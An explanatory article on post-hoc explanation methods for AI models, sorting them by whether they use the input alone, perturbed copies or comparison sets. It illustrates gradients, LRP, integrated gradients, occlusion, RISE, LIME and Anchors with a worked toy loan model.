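# What post-hoc explanations of AI models are computed from: single inputs, perturbed copies and comparison sets

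## What an explanation of a trained model is computed from

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's behaviour that a separate method computes after training, without changing the model. It may be a heat map over a photograph, a ranked list of the factors behind a credit score, or a similar case from the past. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) counts more than 100 such explainable AI (XAI) algorithms across 30 surveys, and about 82% of them appear in fewer than five. All these methods work only from the trained model and the inputs they examine it on, so what an explanation can mean depends a good deal on which inputs the method examines.

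### Trained models and the need for reasons

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes machine learning as a process in which people formulate a prediction task and collect examples with known answers, and a learning algorithm then searches for the rule that performs best on them. The resulting trained model is a function, usually written *f*, that takes an input and returns an output. A single input, such as a loan application, an image or a prompt to a chatbot, is an *instance*, and the quantities that make it up (an income, a pixel, a word) are its *features*. Some models return a number. Others choose among several possible outputs, and typically give each one a raw score, called a *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities.

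The rule the algorithm finds can combine features in such complex ways that even the people who trained the model cannot restate it in terms they can follow. This matters most to the people affected by the model's decisions. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, gives the example of a refused loan, where the applicant should be able to judge whether the refusal rested on valid criteria or on something like a proxy for skin colour.

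Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rules for credit decisions, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used their data, and the algorithm alone would not count as an explanation.

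An invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, shows why the algorithm alone falls short. It scores each application on three features:

*f* = income × savings − 2 × debt

The lender approves any application that scores 6 or more. One applicant has an income of 3, savings of 2 and a debt of 1 in the lender's units, written as (3, 2, 1). This application scores 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, so the lender refuses it. Another application, (2, 4, 0), scores 2 × 4 − 2 × 0 = 8, so the lender approves it.

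This toy model is a single line of arithmetic, while a real credit model might have thousands of learned parameters. But like real models, it has inputs that interact. It multiplies income by savings, so the effect of extra income depends on how much the applicant has saved, and no fixed weight for income describes the model everywhere. Even with the whole formula visible, the question "why did the lender refuse the first applicant?" has no single answer until someone specifies what kind of answer they want.

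### Post-hoc, local and global explanations

The alternative to explaining a model afterwards is to train one that people can read, such as a linear regression or a short decision tree. Researchers call this *ante-hoc* or *intrinsic* explainability. Speith reports a common belief that readable models are less accurate, along with a well-known dissent from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such models can handle most, if not all, problems given enough time and expertise. Even a decision tree becomes a black box when it has thousands of branches, and it may then need a post-hoc method.

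*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes post-hoc methods as developed independently of the model's architecture and training, though often with a simple requirement, such as that the model be differentiable (so that one can compute how its output responds to tiny changes) or that the training data be known. Engineers can therefore pick the most accurate model first and explain it later. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) treats this separation as the defining feature of the post-hoc setting.

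A drawback of post-hoc explanation, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out, is that the explanation is an output of the explanation method and not of the model, so it may misdescribe what the model does. *Faithfulness* is the usual word for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A clear and plausible explanation can still have low faithfulness.

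Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define *global* explanations as covering the model and its logic as a whole, and *local* ones as covering individual decisions. For the loan model, "how does debt affect scores in general?" is a global question and "why did this application score 4?" is a local one. Most widely used methods are local. Some methods fall between the two because they describe a subgroup of inputs, and Carrillo and colleagues note that one can combine many single explanations to work towards an account of the whole model.

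### Attribution

The commonest local explanation is an *attribution*: a score for each feature saying how much it contributed to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the credit or blame for a prediction. Many methods also require the numbers to add up. If *x* is the instance, *x′* is some other input that serves as a starting point, and φ₁ to φ_d are the scores of the *d* features, then

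φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)

The starting point *x′* is a *reference input*, often called a *baseline*, which stands for "feature absent" or "normal case". The scores therefore divide up a difference between two outputs, and changing the reference input generally changes that difference.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses "attribution" for methods that credit an output to training examples or to parts inside the model, such as single neurons. Without a qualifier, the word nearly always means feature attribution.

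An attribution describes the model and provides little information about the world outside it. A large negative attribution for debt means that debt lowered this application's score relative to the reference. Whether paying off a debt makes a borrower more reliable is a separate causal question, and Sarpong and Commey regard confusing the two as a major source of misreading. The CFPB's commentary makes the same distinction by requiring a lender whose scoring system counts the age of an applicant's car to give that as a reason, even if nobody can see how the car's age relates to creditworthiness.

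### Three sources of information

A post-hoc method can compute its explanation from the instance alone, from *perturbed copies* of it, or from a *comparison set*. Perturbed copies are versions of the instance with some features changed, hidden or removed. A comparison set consists of other inputs, real or constructed, that the method compares the instance with.

| Source of information | Inputs the model must run on | Question the result can answer |
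|---|---|---|
| The instance alone | The instance | How strongly would the output respond to a tiny change in each feature, starting from here? |
| Perturbed copies | The instance and altered versions of it | What happens to the output when these features change or go missing? |
| A comparison set | The instance and the other inputs | How does this instance resemble or differ from those, and why did it get this output rather than theirs? |

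Running the loan model only on (3, 2, 1) yields one number, 4. To learn more from that run, a method has to use the model's internals. Usually it differentiates the output with respect to each feature, which measures how steeply the score rises or falls at that exact point. According to Zhang and colleagues, this takes only one or a few forward and backward passes through the model, however many features there are. But the slope describes the score only near that point, and it may be a poor guide to what happens after a large change.

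Methods that use perturbed copies only need to submit inputs and read outputs, so they work without access to the model's internals. For example, a user can change the debt from 1 to 0, run the model on (3, 2, 0) and compare the two scores. Each feature requires at least one extra run, and testing features in combination requires far more. Three features have 8 possible subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so methods that consider combinations usually sample them.

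Many of these methods work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks such a method down into three choices: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. For most models, removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The loan formula, for example, cannot run without an income, and it would treat an income of zero as a very low income, not a missing one.

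An explanation that uses a comparison set contrasts the case with other cases. The refused applicant could be compared with the approved one, (2, 4, 0), or with everyone who applied last year. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may choose the reasons to disclose by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants. These averages can differ, so one refusal can have two different lists of reasons, each correct for its own comparison.

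The European court suggested telling the customer how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is information about perturbed copies, and a lender could fully follow the American commentary without ever obtaining it.

Some explanations based on a comparison set are *contrastive*, meaning they explain why the model produced one output (the *fact*) rather than a named alternative (the *foil*). A *pointwise* explanation covers why the output occurred without naming an alternative. Comparison sets have other uses. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) catalogues methods that retrieve similar cases, find the nearest case with a different output, trace a prediction to influential training examples, or pick out prototypes, which are typical cases that stand for a whole class.

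### How existing taxonomies sort the methods

Surveys rarely classify explanation methods mainly by the information they are computed from. Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or discussed taxonomies of explanation methods, and found only three distinctions that they generally shared: ante-hoc or post-hoc, local or global, and *model-agnostic* or *model-specific*. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, whereas a model-specific one relies on the internals of a particular type of model. Beyond these distinctions, some papers sorted methods by how they function, some by what they produce, some along several independent dimensions such as output format, and some by a mixture of these.

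One method can therefore appear under several headings. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs on perturbed copies of an input, appears in Speith's comparison as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a feature-importance method. All three labels are defensible. Taxonomies conflict more directly over Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two attribution methods for neural networks. One lists DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, and another does the reverse. Asking what the methods compare the instance with resolves part of the confusion, because both measure contributions against a reference input, however they calculate them.

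Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys to merge their categories into one scheme, which includes "required input." They cover it in a short paragraph, noting that methods usually need the model, many also need data samples, and some need user feedback. They discuss model access and the local–global distinction much more fully. Newer work has kept the familiar categories. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sorts methods by scope, dependence on the model, type of explanation and timing.

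These categories are useful for choosing software, since an engineer who cannot see inside a vendor's model has to know which methods are model-agnostic. But two explanations can both be "local, post-hoc, model-agnostic" and still answer different questions, as when one compares a refused applicant with applicants who were barely approved and the other compares the same applicant with everybody.

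Carrillo and colleagues come closer by dividing model-agnostic methods into a perturbation approach, which distorts the instance, and a contrastive approach, which compares it with a nearby reference group. Sarpong and Commey cover only additive attributions but go further, classifying them by their mathematical ingredients, including the reference, how a method represents an absent feature, and the distribution from which it draws perturbed inputs.

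Such choices appear to matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. Zhang and colleagues describe a result by Han and colleagues that suggests one reason for the disagreement. Eight prominent methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler one near the instance. They differ only in which inputs count as near and how they measure the approximation error. So part of the disagreement comes from methods using different inputs to approximate the same model.

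### Methods that mix sources

Many methods use more than one of the three sources. SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Each combination leaves some features out, and SHAP fills the gaps with values from *reference data* (also called *background data*), a set of reference inputs. If the approved applicant is the reference, one of the inputs SHAP tries is (3, 4, 0), which combines the refused applicant's income with the approved applicant's savings and debt. This input is a perturbed copy whose replacement values come from a comparison set. Carrillo and colleagues classify SHAP as a perturbation method, which describes the procedure accurately but leaves out where the replacement values come from.

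Integrated Gradients combines the model's internals, a series of altered inputs and a comparison in one calculation. It adds up slopes at points along a path from a reference input to the instance. A *counterfactual*, a changed version of the instance that receives a different output, also fits more than one category. Methods often find counterfactuals by searching through perturbed copies, but *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) groups them with methods that explain by comparison with relevant neighbours, because the finished explanation presents two cases side by side.

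An explanation can also rely on a comparison that nobody chose. When LIME explains an image, it may hide a patch by painting it black, which makes black the reference whether or not the model treats black as missing content. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive attribution method needs an explicit or implicit reference point, and the all-zeros input is a common default in software. For the loan model, that input would be an applicant with no income, no savings and no debt.

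## Explanations computed from the input alone

In a *forward pass*, a computer runs a neural network on one input by calculating a value for every unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. A *backward pass* then applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input to find how steeply the output responds to each of those values. Developers train networks by repeating the two passes many times. The explanation methods that need the least computation run each pass once, on the input being explained.

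### The gradient

At the input, the backward pass yields the *gradient*, a list with one slope per feature:

∇*f*(*x*) = (∂*f*/∂*x*₁, …, ∂*f*/∂*x*_d)

In the loan model, *f* = income × savings − 2 × debt, the slope for income equals the applicant's savings, the slope for savings equals the income, and the slope for debt is always −2. The refused applicant has an income of 3, savings of 2 and debt of 1, so the gradient is (2, 3, −2). Savings have the steepest slope, and one more unit of savings would raise the score from 4 to 7, above the pass mark of 6. The gradient is less accurate when features change together. Adding the slopes for income and savings gives a predicted rise of 5 points for one more unit of each, but the score would rise by 6.

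For a photograph, the gradient contains a slope for each pixel, and people usually display it as a heat map, or *saliency map*. Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a long vector of numbers, so each token has many slopes. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) combine a token's slopes into one score by summing their absolute values or squares, which discards the direction of the effect. Slopes in deep networks tend to be noisy, and SmoothGrad tries to reduce the noise by averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the input.

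For some purposes the slope is the right quantity. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that weather forecasters have long computed it, under the name adjoint sensitivity, for instance to trace how errors in a forecast grow. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that people typically care about larger changes, such as removing a feature, and that someone who receives a finished model may be unable to check whether its slopes still predict the effect of changes that large. Their company, Guide Labs, trains language models to be interpretable from the start, so it has a stake in the argument.

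### Gradient × input

The simplest way to turn slopes into contributions is to multiply each one by the feature's value:

φᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

This is exactly right in a linear model, where a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 3 adds 6 to the output. For the refused applicant, the formula gives 3 × 2 = 6 for income, 2 × 3 = 6 for savings and 1 × (−2) = −2 for debt. These add up to 10, although the score is 4.

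The extra 6 comes from double counting. The model adds income × savings = 6 to the score once, but the slope for income contains savings and the slope for savings contains income, so each feature gets credit for the whole product. With a product of three features, each would get full credit, and the total credit would be three times the product.

Each number is still correct for a single feature. Setting income to zero would lower this applicant's score by 6 points, and so would setting savings to zero. But setting both to zero would also lower it by 6 points, not 12, so it is a mistake to read the numbers as shares of the score.

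Higgs and colleagues explain that gradient × input measures the instance against an all-zero input, even though it never runs the model on one. The sum of the scores approximates *f*(*x*) − *f*(0) by a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at one point in a straight line. The meaning of zero depends on how the developer prepared the data. Suppose the average income is 3 and the lender's software subtracts it from every application before running an equivalent model. The applicant's income now enters as 0 and gets a score of 0 instead of 6, although neither the application nor the decision has changed.

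### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, applies a similar idea partway through an image network. Convolutional networks turn a picture into a stack of *feature maps*, grids that record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*-th map in one of the last such layers, *Z* the number of cells in it, and *y* the logit of the class to explain. Grad-CAM first averages the slopes over each map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

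*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ(cell), summed over all cells

heat map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏ)

Because the late layers have coarse grids, the heat map marks regions rather than individual pixels. Taking the maximum with zero removes every cell that counts against the class, so a Grad-CAM heat map for "dog" cannot show which regions lowered the dog score. The method also needs feature maps, which the loan model and most language models lack, though Chefer and colleagues adapted it to transformers by weighting the last layer's attention map with its gradient.

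### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) in 2015. LRP passes the output score, called *relevance*, backwards through the model, rather than passing slopes. It divides the score among the units of the previous layer, then the layer before that, until it reaches the features. Ideally, no relevance is gained or lost on the way, so the features' scores add up to the output, a property called *conservation*.

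In most layers, a unit *j* adds up its inputs *a*ᵢ multiplied by weights *w*ᵢⱼ, plus a constant *b*ⱼ called a bias, to get a total *z*ⱼ. The standard rule, the ε-rule, sends relevance back in proportion to what each input put in:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε × sign(*z*ⱼ))] × *R*ⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero. When a single unit only passes through a nonlinear function, its relevance stays the same. Biases absorb part of the relevance. Arras and colleagues note that the features' scores match the output exactly only when all biases are zero.

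In the loan model, the last step adds 6 (income × savings) and −2 (the debt term) to make 4. The ε-rule gives the product 6/4 of the relevance, which is 6, and debt −2/4 of it, which is −2, so the total of 4 is conserved. The 6 must then be divided between income and savings, but the ε-rule is made for sums and doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the factors of a product.

LRP is a family of rules, and the choice of rule changes the result. One common variant, α1β0, passes back only positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues consider this reasonable for finding evidence in favour of a class but misleading for forecasting a quantity, where opposing influences matter as much as supporting ones. For the refused applicant, α1β0 would give debt no relevance.

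### AttnLRP and the products inside transformers

The problem of dividing a product is central to the *transformer*, the architecture behind most current language models. Its *attention* layers update each token's representation with a weighted mixture of vectors from other tokens:

*O* = *A* × *V*, where *A* = softmax(*Q* × *K*ᵀ / √*d*)

Here *V* holds the vectors to mix and *A* holds the weights. The model computes the weights from the text too. It multiplies two other sets of vectors, *Q* and *K*, to get raw scores, then applies the *softmax* function to turn those scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

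Ali and colleagues handled this in 2022 with a method later called CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants so that all relevance goes to *V*. Similarly, treating income as a fixed multiplier in the loan model would give scores of (0, 6, −2), which add up to 4 but give income no relevance.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide a product equally among its factors. Income and savings each get 3, and the loan attribution becomes (3, 3, −2). They prove that an equal split is also what Shapley values, a method of division from game theory, would give with zero as the reference input. Applied to attention, the rule sends half the relevance to the weights and half to the mixed vectors:

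*R*(*V*ᵢₚ) = Σⱼ [*A*ⱼᵢ*V*ᵢₚ / (2*O*ⱼₚ + ε)] × *R*(*O*ⱼₚ)

The relevance that reaches the weights must then pass through the softmax. If *x*ᵢ is a raw score and *s*ᵢ the weight that the softmax produces from it, the rule is

*R*(*x*ᵢ) = *x*ᵢ × (*R*(*s*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ × Σⱼ *R*(*s*ⱼ))

This step does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by arguing that a softmax has a kind of built-in bias, since it produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. They let relevance pass unchanged through the layers that rescale a token's vector, where an ordinary linear approximation could lose about 99% of it.

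All of this takes about as long as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the attribution as *x* ⊙ ∇̃*f*(*x*), or gradient × input with a modified gradient. For the loan model, the modification halves the slopes for the two inputs in the product, changing the gradient from (2, 3, −2) to (1, 1.5, −2). Multiplying by the input (3, 2, 1) again gives (3, 3, −2).

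Under equal splitting, two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations if they multiply in different orders. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network that multiplies the first two numbers first gives them 6 each and the third number 12. A network that starts with the last two gives the first number 12 and the others 6 each. Two small attention networks with identical weights and outputs multiplied their matrices in different orders, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. *Revisiting LRP* separately objects that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the part of the model that encodes each token's position, which also violates conservation.

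### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can be essential to an output and still have a slope of zero. Suppose the lender caps all scores at 6, since it approves anything higher anyway. The approved applicant, (2, 4, 0), would have scored 8 and now scores 6. Slightly changing income, savings or debt doesn't change the capped score, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0), and so is gradient × input. Yet with no income or no savings, the applicant would score 0. This is *saturation*. The output has levelled off, so slopes at the instance no longer show which features produced it. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 also saturate, which is one reason to explain logits instead.

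*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the instance *x*:

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

With an all-zero reference, the capped score rises along the first 87% of the path and is flat after that. Adding up the slopes gives (3, 3, 0), so income and savings each get credit for 3 of the 6 points.

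For the refused applicant and the original model, the path runs through the points (3α, 2α, α), where the gradient is (2α, 3α, −2). As α goes from 0 to 1, the gradient averages (1, 1.5, −2). Multiplying this average by the change in each input, (3, 2, 1), gives (3, 3, −2). These values add up to 4, which is the applicant's score minus the reference's score of 0. The values from integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called *completeness*.

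However, the improved method no longer uses the instance alone, and it needs a backward pass at many points along the path. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows how closely the method is related to gradient × input. With a zero reference, it fits a linear model to the slopes at scaled-down copies of the instance, from 0% to 100% of its size. As that range shrinks towards 100%, the result becomes gradient × input. Han and colleagues also prove that for a model more complex than its explanation, an explanation that is accurate over one set of inputs must be inaccurate over another, so no method is best until someone specifies which inputs matter.

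Completeness is also easy to overrate. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would respond to changes near the instance. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The loan example gives a sense of why the theorem holds, since income's score of 3 equals neither its slope of 2 nor the 6 points that the applicant would lose without it.

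### What a different reference input does

Using the approved applicant, (2, 4, 0), as the reference changes the attribution for the same refusal to (3, −5, −2), which adds up to −4, the difference between the two scores. The value for savings changes from +3 to −5 because the refused applicant's savings raise the score compared with having none, but are the largest reason it is lower than the approved applicant's score.

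Higgs and colleagues observed the same effect in a trained network. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that weather scientists use as a standard small example of chaos. Its state has three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and traces a two-lobed butterfly shape over time. States near the middle can easily switch from one lobe to the other. They trained a small neural network to forecast the state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then mapped how much each variable mattered at thousands of points.

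With the system's average state as the reference, integrated gradients assigned about equal importance to the two lobes, and *y* was the most important variable overall. The researchers then changed only the reference, to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe. Importance fell to almost nothing near the new reference and grew towards the middle and the right lobe, where states differed most from it. They consider neither map wrong, because each explains a different comparison. They conclude that nobody can interpret an attribution map without knowing its reference, and that an "important" variable may simply be the one that differs most from that reference.

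The choice of reference mattered in practice in a climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, where a network predicted average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. With a reference of 0°C everywhere, the attributions covered much of the tropics and subtropics. When the reference was the 1850–1880 average, they showed which regions had made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period.

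When compared with one another in the Lorenz experiment, the methods formed three groups: plain gradients, gradient × input with LRP, and integrated gradients with Shapley values. Gradient × input correlated at 0.95 with LRP under the ε-rule but at only 0.68 under the α1β0-rule. Higgs and colleagues regard only the plain gradient as free of a reference, because even LRP's propagation rules set one implicitly.

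### Testing whether the scores reflect the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo, now a co-author of the Guide Labs paper, and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which set two tests as a minimum standard. The first replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and recomputed the heat maps. A map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the network has learned. The second checked whether the maps changed when the network was trained on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed, though its sharp outlines of objects had looked convincing. A method that passes does respond to the model, but its scores may still be inaccurate.

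More recent studies delete or mask tokens and check whether the output changes as the scores predict. Achtibat and colleagues, who introduced AttnLRP, tested it on Llama 2 predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. They compared the effect of removing the most relevant tokens first with that of removing the least relevant first. Random scores get about 0 on this measure, while gradient × input reached 0.18, integrated gradients 4.05, CP-LRP 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93.

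You et al. (2025) ran a similar comparison on BERT, an older and smaller transformer, which they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The SST dataset contains single sentences, while IMDB contains whole reviews. The researchers added a second measure, the correlation with *leave-one-out* scores, which are calculated by masking each token in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

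| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal-order score, SST | Removal-order score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both LRP methods clearly beat integrated gradients, but which of the two does better depends on the measure and the dataset. On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, even though CP-LRP ignores how the model computes its attention weights. You et al. attribute this to errors that AttnLRP's softmax rule introduces, mostly in the middle and later layers. The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the measures themselves. On IMDB, leave-one-out gets less than half the removal-order score of either LRP method,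 probably because a long review repeats its point and masking one word at a time misses the repetition.

The advantage over gradients also appears in newer language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which applies LRP to the difference between two outputs, includes a test on 60 model failures. Altering the tokens that AttnLRP or CP-LRP ranked highest fixed every failure, after an average of 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP and 2.0 for CP-LRP. Using the plain gradient's ranking left some failures unfixed.

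Some of these comparisons may favor methods that give higher scores, whether or not they are more faithful. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. If a method gives higher scores on average, the test keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less and the method looks more faithful. The proposed correction rescales the scores so that the test keeps the same expected amount of text for every method. The corrected test still depends on how the model reacts to text with pieces missing, and You and colleagues acknowledge that their masking may produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

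## Explanations computed from perturbed copies of the input

Anyone who can submit inputs to a model and read its outputs can explain a prediction by making altered copies of the input, running the model on each one, and summarising how the output changed.

Many of these methods alter the input by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* identifies 26 such methods, which differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. A removal rule, such as replacing removed features with zeros, turns the model *f* into a function *F*(*S*), which returns an output when only the features in the set *S* remain. *F* has a value for every possible set of features, and the summary condenses these values into a form that a person can read. The three choices are independent, and the paper's experiments cover 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

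### Occlusion

*Occlusion*, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, removes one feature at a time and records how far the output drops:

φᵢ = *F*(all features) − *F*(all features except *i*)

Covering a single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output, so occlusion covers a whole square and moves it across the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64 × 64 pixel square across 224 × 224 pixel images in steps of 8 pixels. This takes 441 runs of the classifier for each image if the square stays within its borders.

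For the refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), with zero as the filler, the score of 4 falls to −2 when either income or savings is removed and rises to 6 when debt is removed. Occlusion therefore gives (6, 6, −2), the same as gradient × input, and counts the product of income and savings twice. Starting instead from an empty application and adding each feature on its own gives (0, 0, −2), because in this model income and savings raise the score only when both are present.

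Occlusion can also miss features. Suppose a different lender scores applicants by the larger of their income and savings, and an applicant has 3 of each. Removing either one leaves the score at 3, so occlusion gives both an attribution of 0, even though the score depends only on them.

### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE to hide many regions at once, in random combinations. For each mask, the software fills a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft transitions, and shifts it by a random distance. It multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens about half of it, and records the probability that the model gives to the class of interest. After *N* masks, the score of a pixel is

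score(pixel) = [1 / (*N* × *m*)] × Σᵢ *f*(image × *M*ᵢ) × *M*ᵢ(pixel)

where *M*ᵢ(pixel) is how visible the *i*-th mask leaves that pixel and *m* is the average visibility. The formula estimates the model's average output over the copies in which the pixel is visible. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks. It also avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can swing a network's output for no meaningful reason.

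In one of the paper's examples, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map placed the evidence for the cow on a black sheep, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

A RISE score is awkward to read because it is an average output, not a difference between outputs. With all eight on/off masks, the loan model's scores are 2 for income, 2 for savings and −0.5 for debt. The average output over all the masks is 0.5, so a fourth feature that the model ignored would score 0.5 instead of 0. *Explaining by Removing* compared several ways of summarising the same census-income model, and RISE's method produced by far the most unusual explanations. Subtracting the average output without each feature from the average with it gives the loan model a more familiar result, (3, 3, −2).

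RISE is still used as a baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks per image as a control for methods that use a network's internals. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, access to the internals has brought no benefit.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which turns the instance into a set of switches. In a text, each switch stands for a word. In an image, it stands for a *superpixel*, a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Turning a switch off deletes the word or greys out the patch. The software leaves a random selection of switches on, runs the model on the resulting copy *z*, and repeats this many times. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the instance *x*:

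π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *D* is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises the weighted squared error

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *z*′ lists the switch positions of the copy *z*. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps it short.

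Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of posts held out from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

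If all eight on/off masks of the loan application count equally, with zero for "off", the best linear fit is

*g* = −1.5 + 3 × (income on) + 3 × (savings on) − 2 × (debt on)

The attribution is (3, 3, −2). The fit is imperfect even for the application itself, giving 2.5 instead of 4, because a sum cannot reproduce a product. The distance weights also affect the attribution. If each switched-off feature cuts a copy's weight to a third, income and savings get 4.5 each. As the weight concentrates on the copies nearest the instance, both scores approach 6, the occlusion result. The choice of σ therefore determines where these two scores fall between 3 and 6, and nothing about the lender or the applicant determines which value is right.

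LIME's software for tables replaces a switched-off number with a random value from a different part of that column's range, so a lender running it on real applications would get different scores than if the number were replaced with zero.

A variant called C-LIME drops the switches and adds a small random amount to each feature. If income changes by *a*, savings by *b* and debt by *c*, the loan score becomes

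4 + 2*a* + 3*b* − 2*c* + *ab*

When the changes are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, the term *ab* has no overall trend in any of the three directions, and the linear fit gives (2, 3, −2), which is the gradient. SmoothGrad gives the same result by averaging the slopes at the same copies. Han and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues with proving that the two methods converge on the same explanation.

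SmoothGrad can improve on the plain gradient where a model's output has levelled off. If the lender caps scores at 6, the approved applicant's gradient is zero. Some noisy copies score below the cap and have non-zero gradients, so the average gradient shows that income and savings matter.

### Anchors

*Anchors* produces a rule instead of a list of scores. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, describes a search for the shortest condition that keeps the prediction the same while everything else varies. A rule's quality depends on its *precision*, the share of copies satisfying the rule that keep the original prediction, and its *coverage*, the share of all copies that satisfy the rule.

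According to *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), the search starts from an empty rule, tries adding each feature's current value as a condition, and estimates each candidate's precision from fresh copies. If no candidate reaches the required precision, 95% by default, the search keeps the most precise one and adds another condition. Among the rules that reach it, the search in principle returns the one with the widest coverage, but *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default software returns the shortest, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

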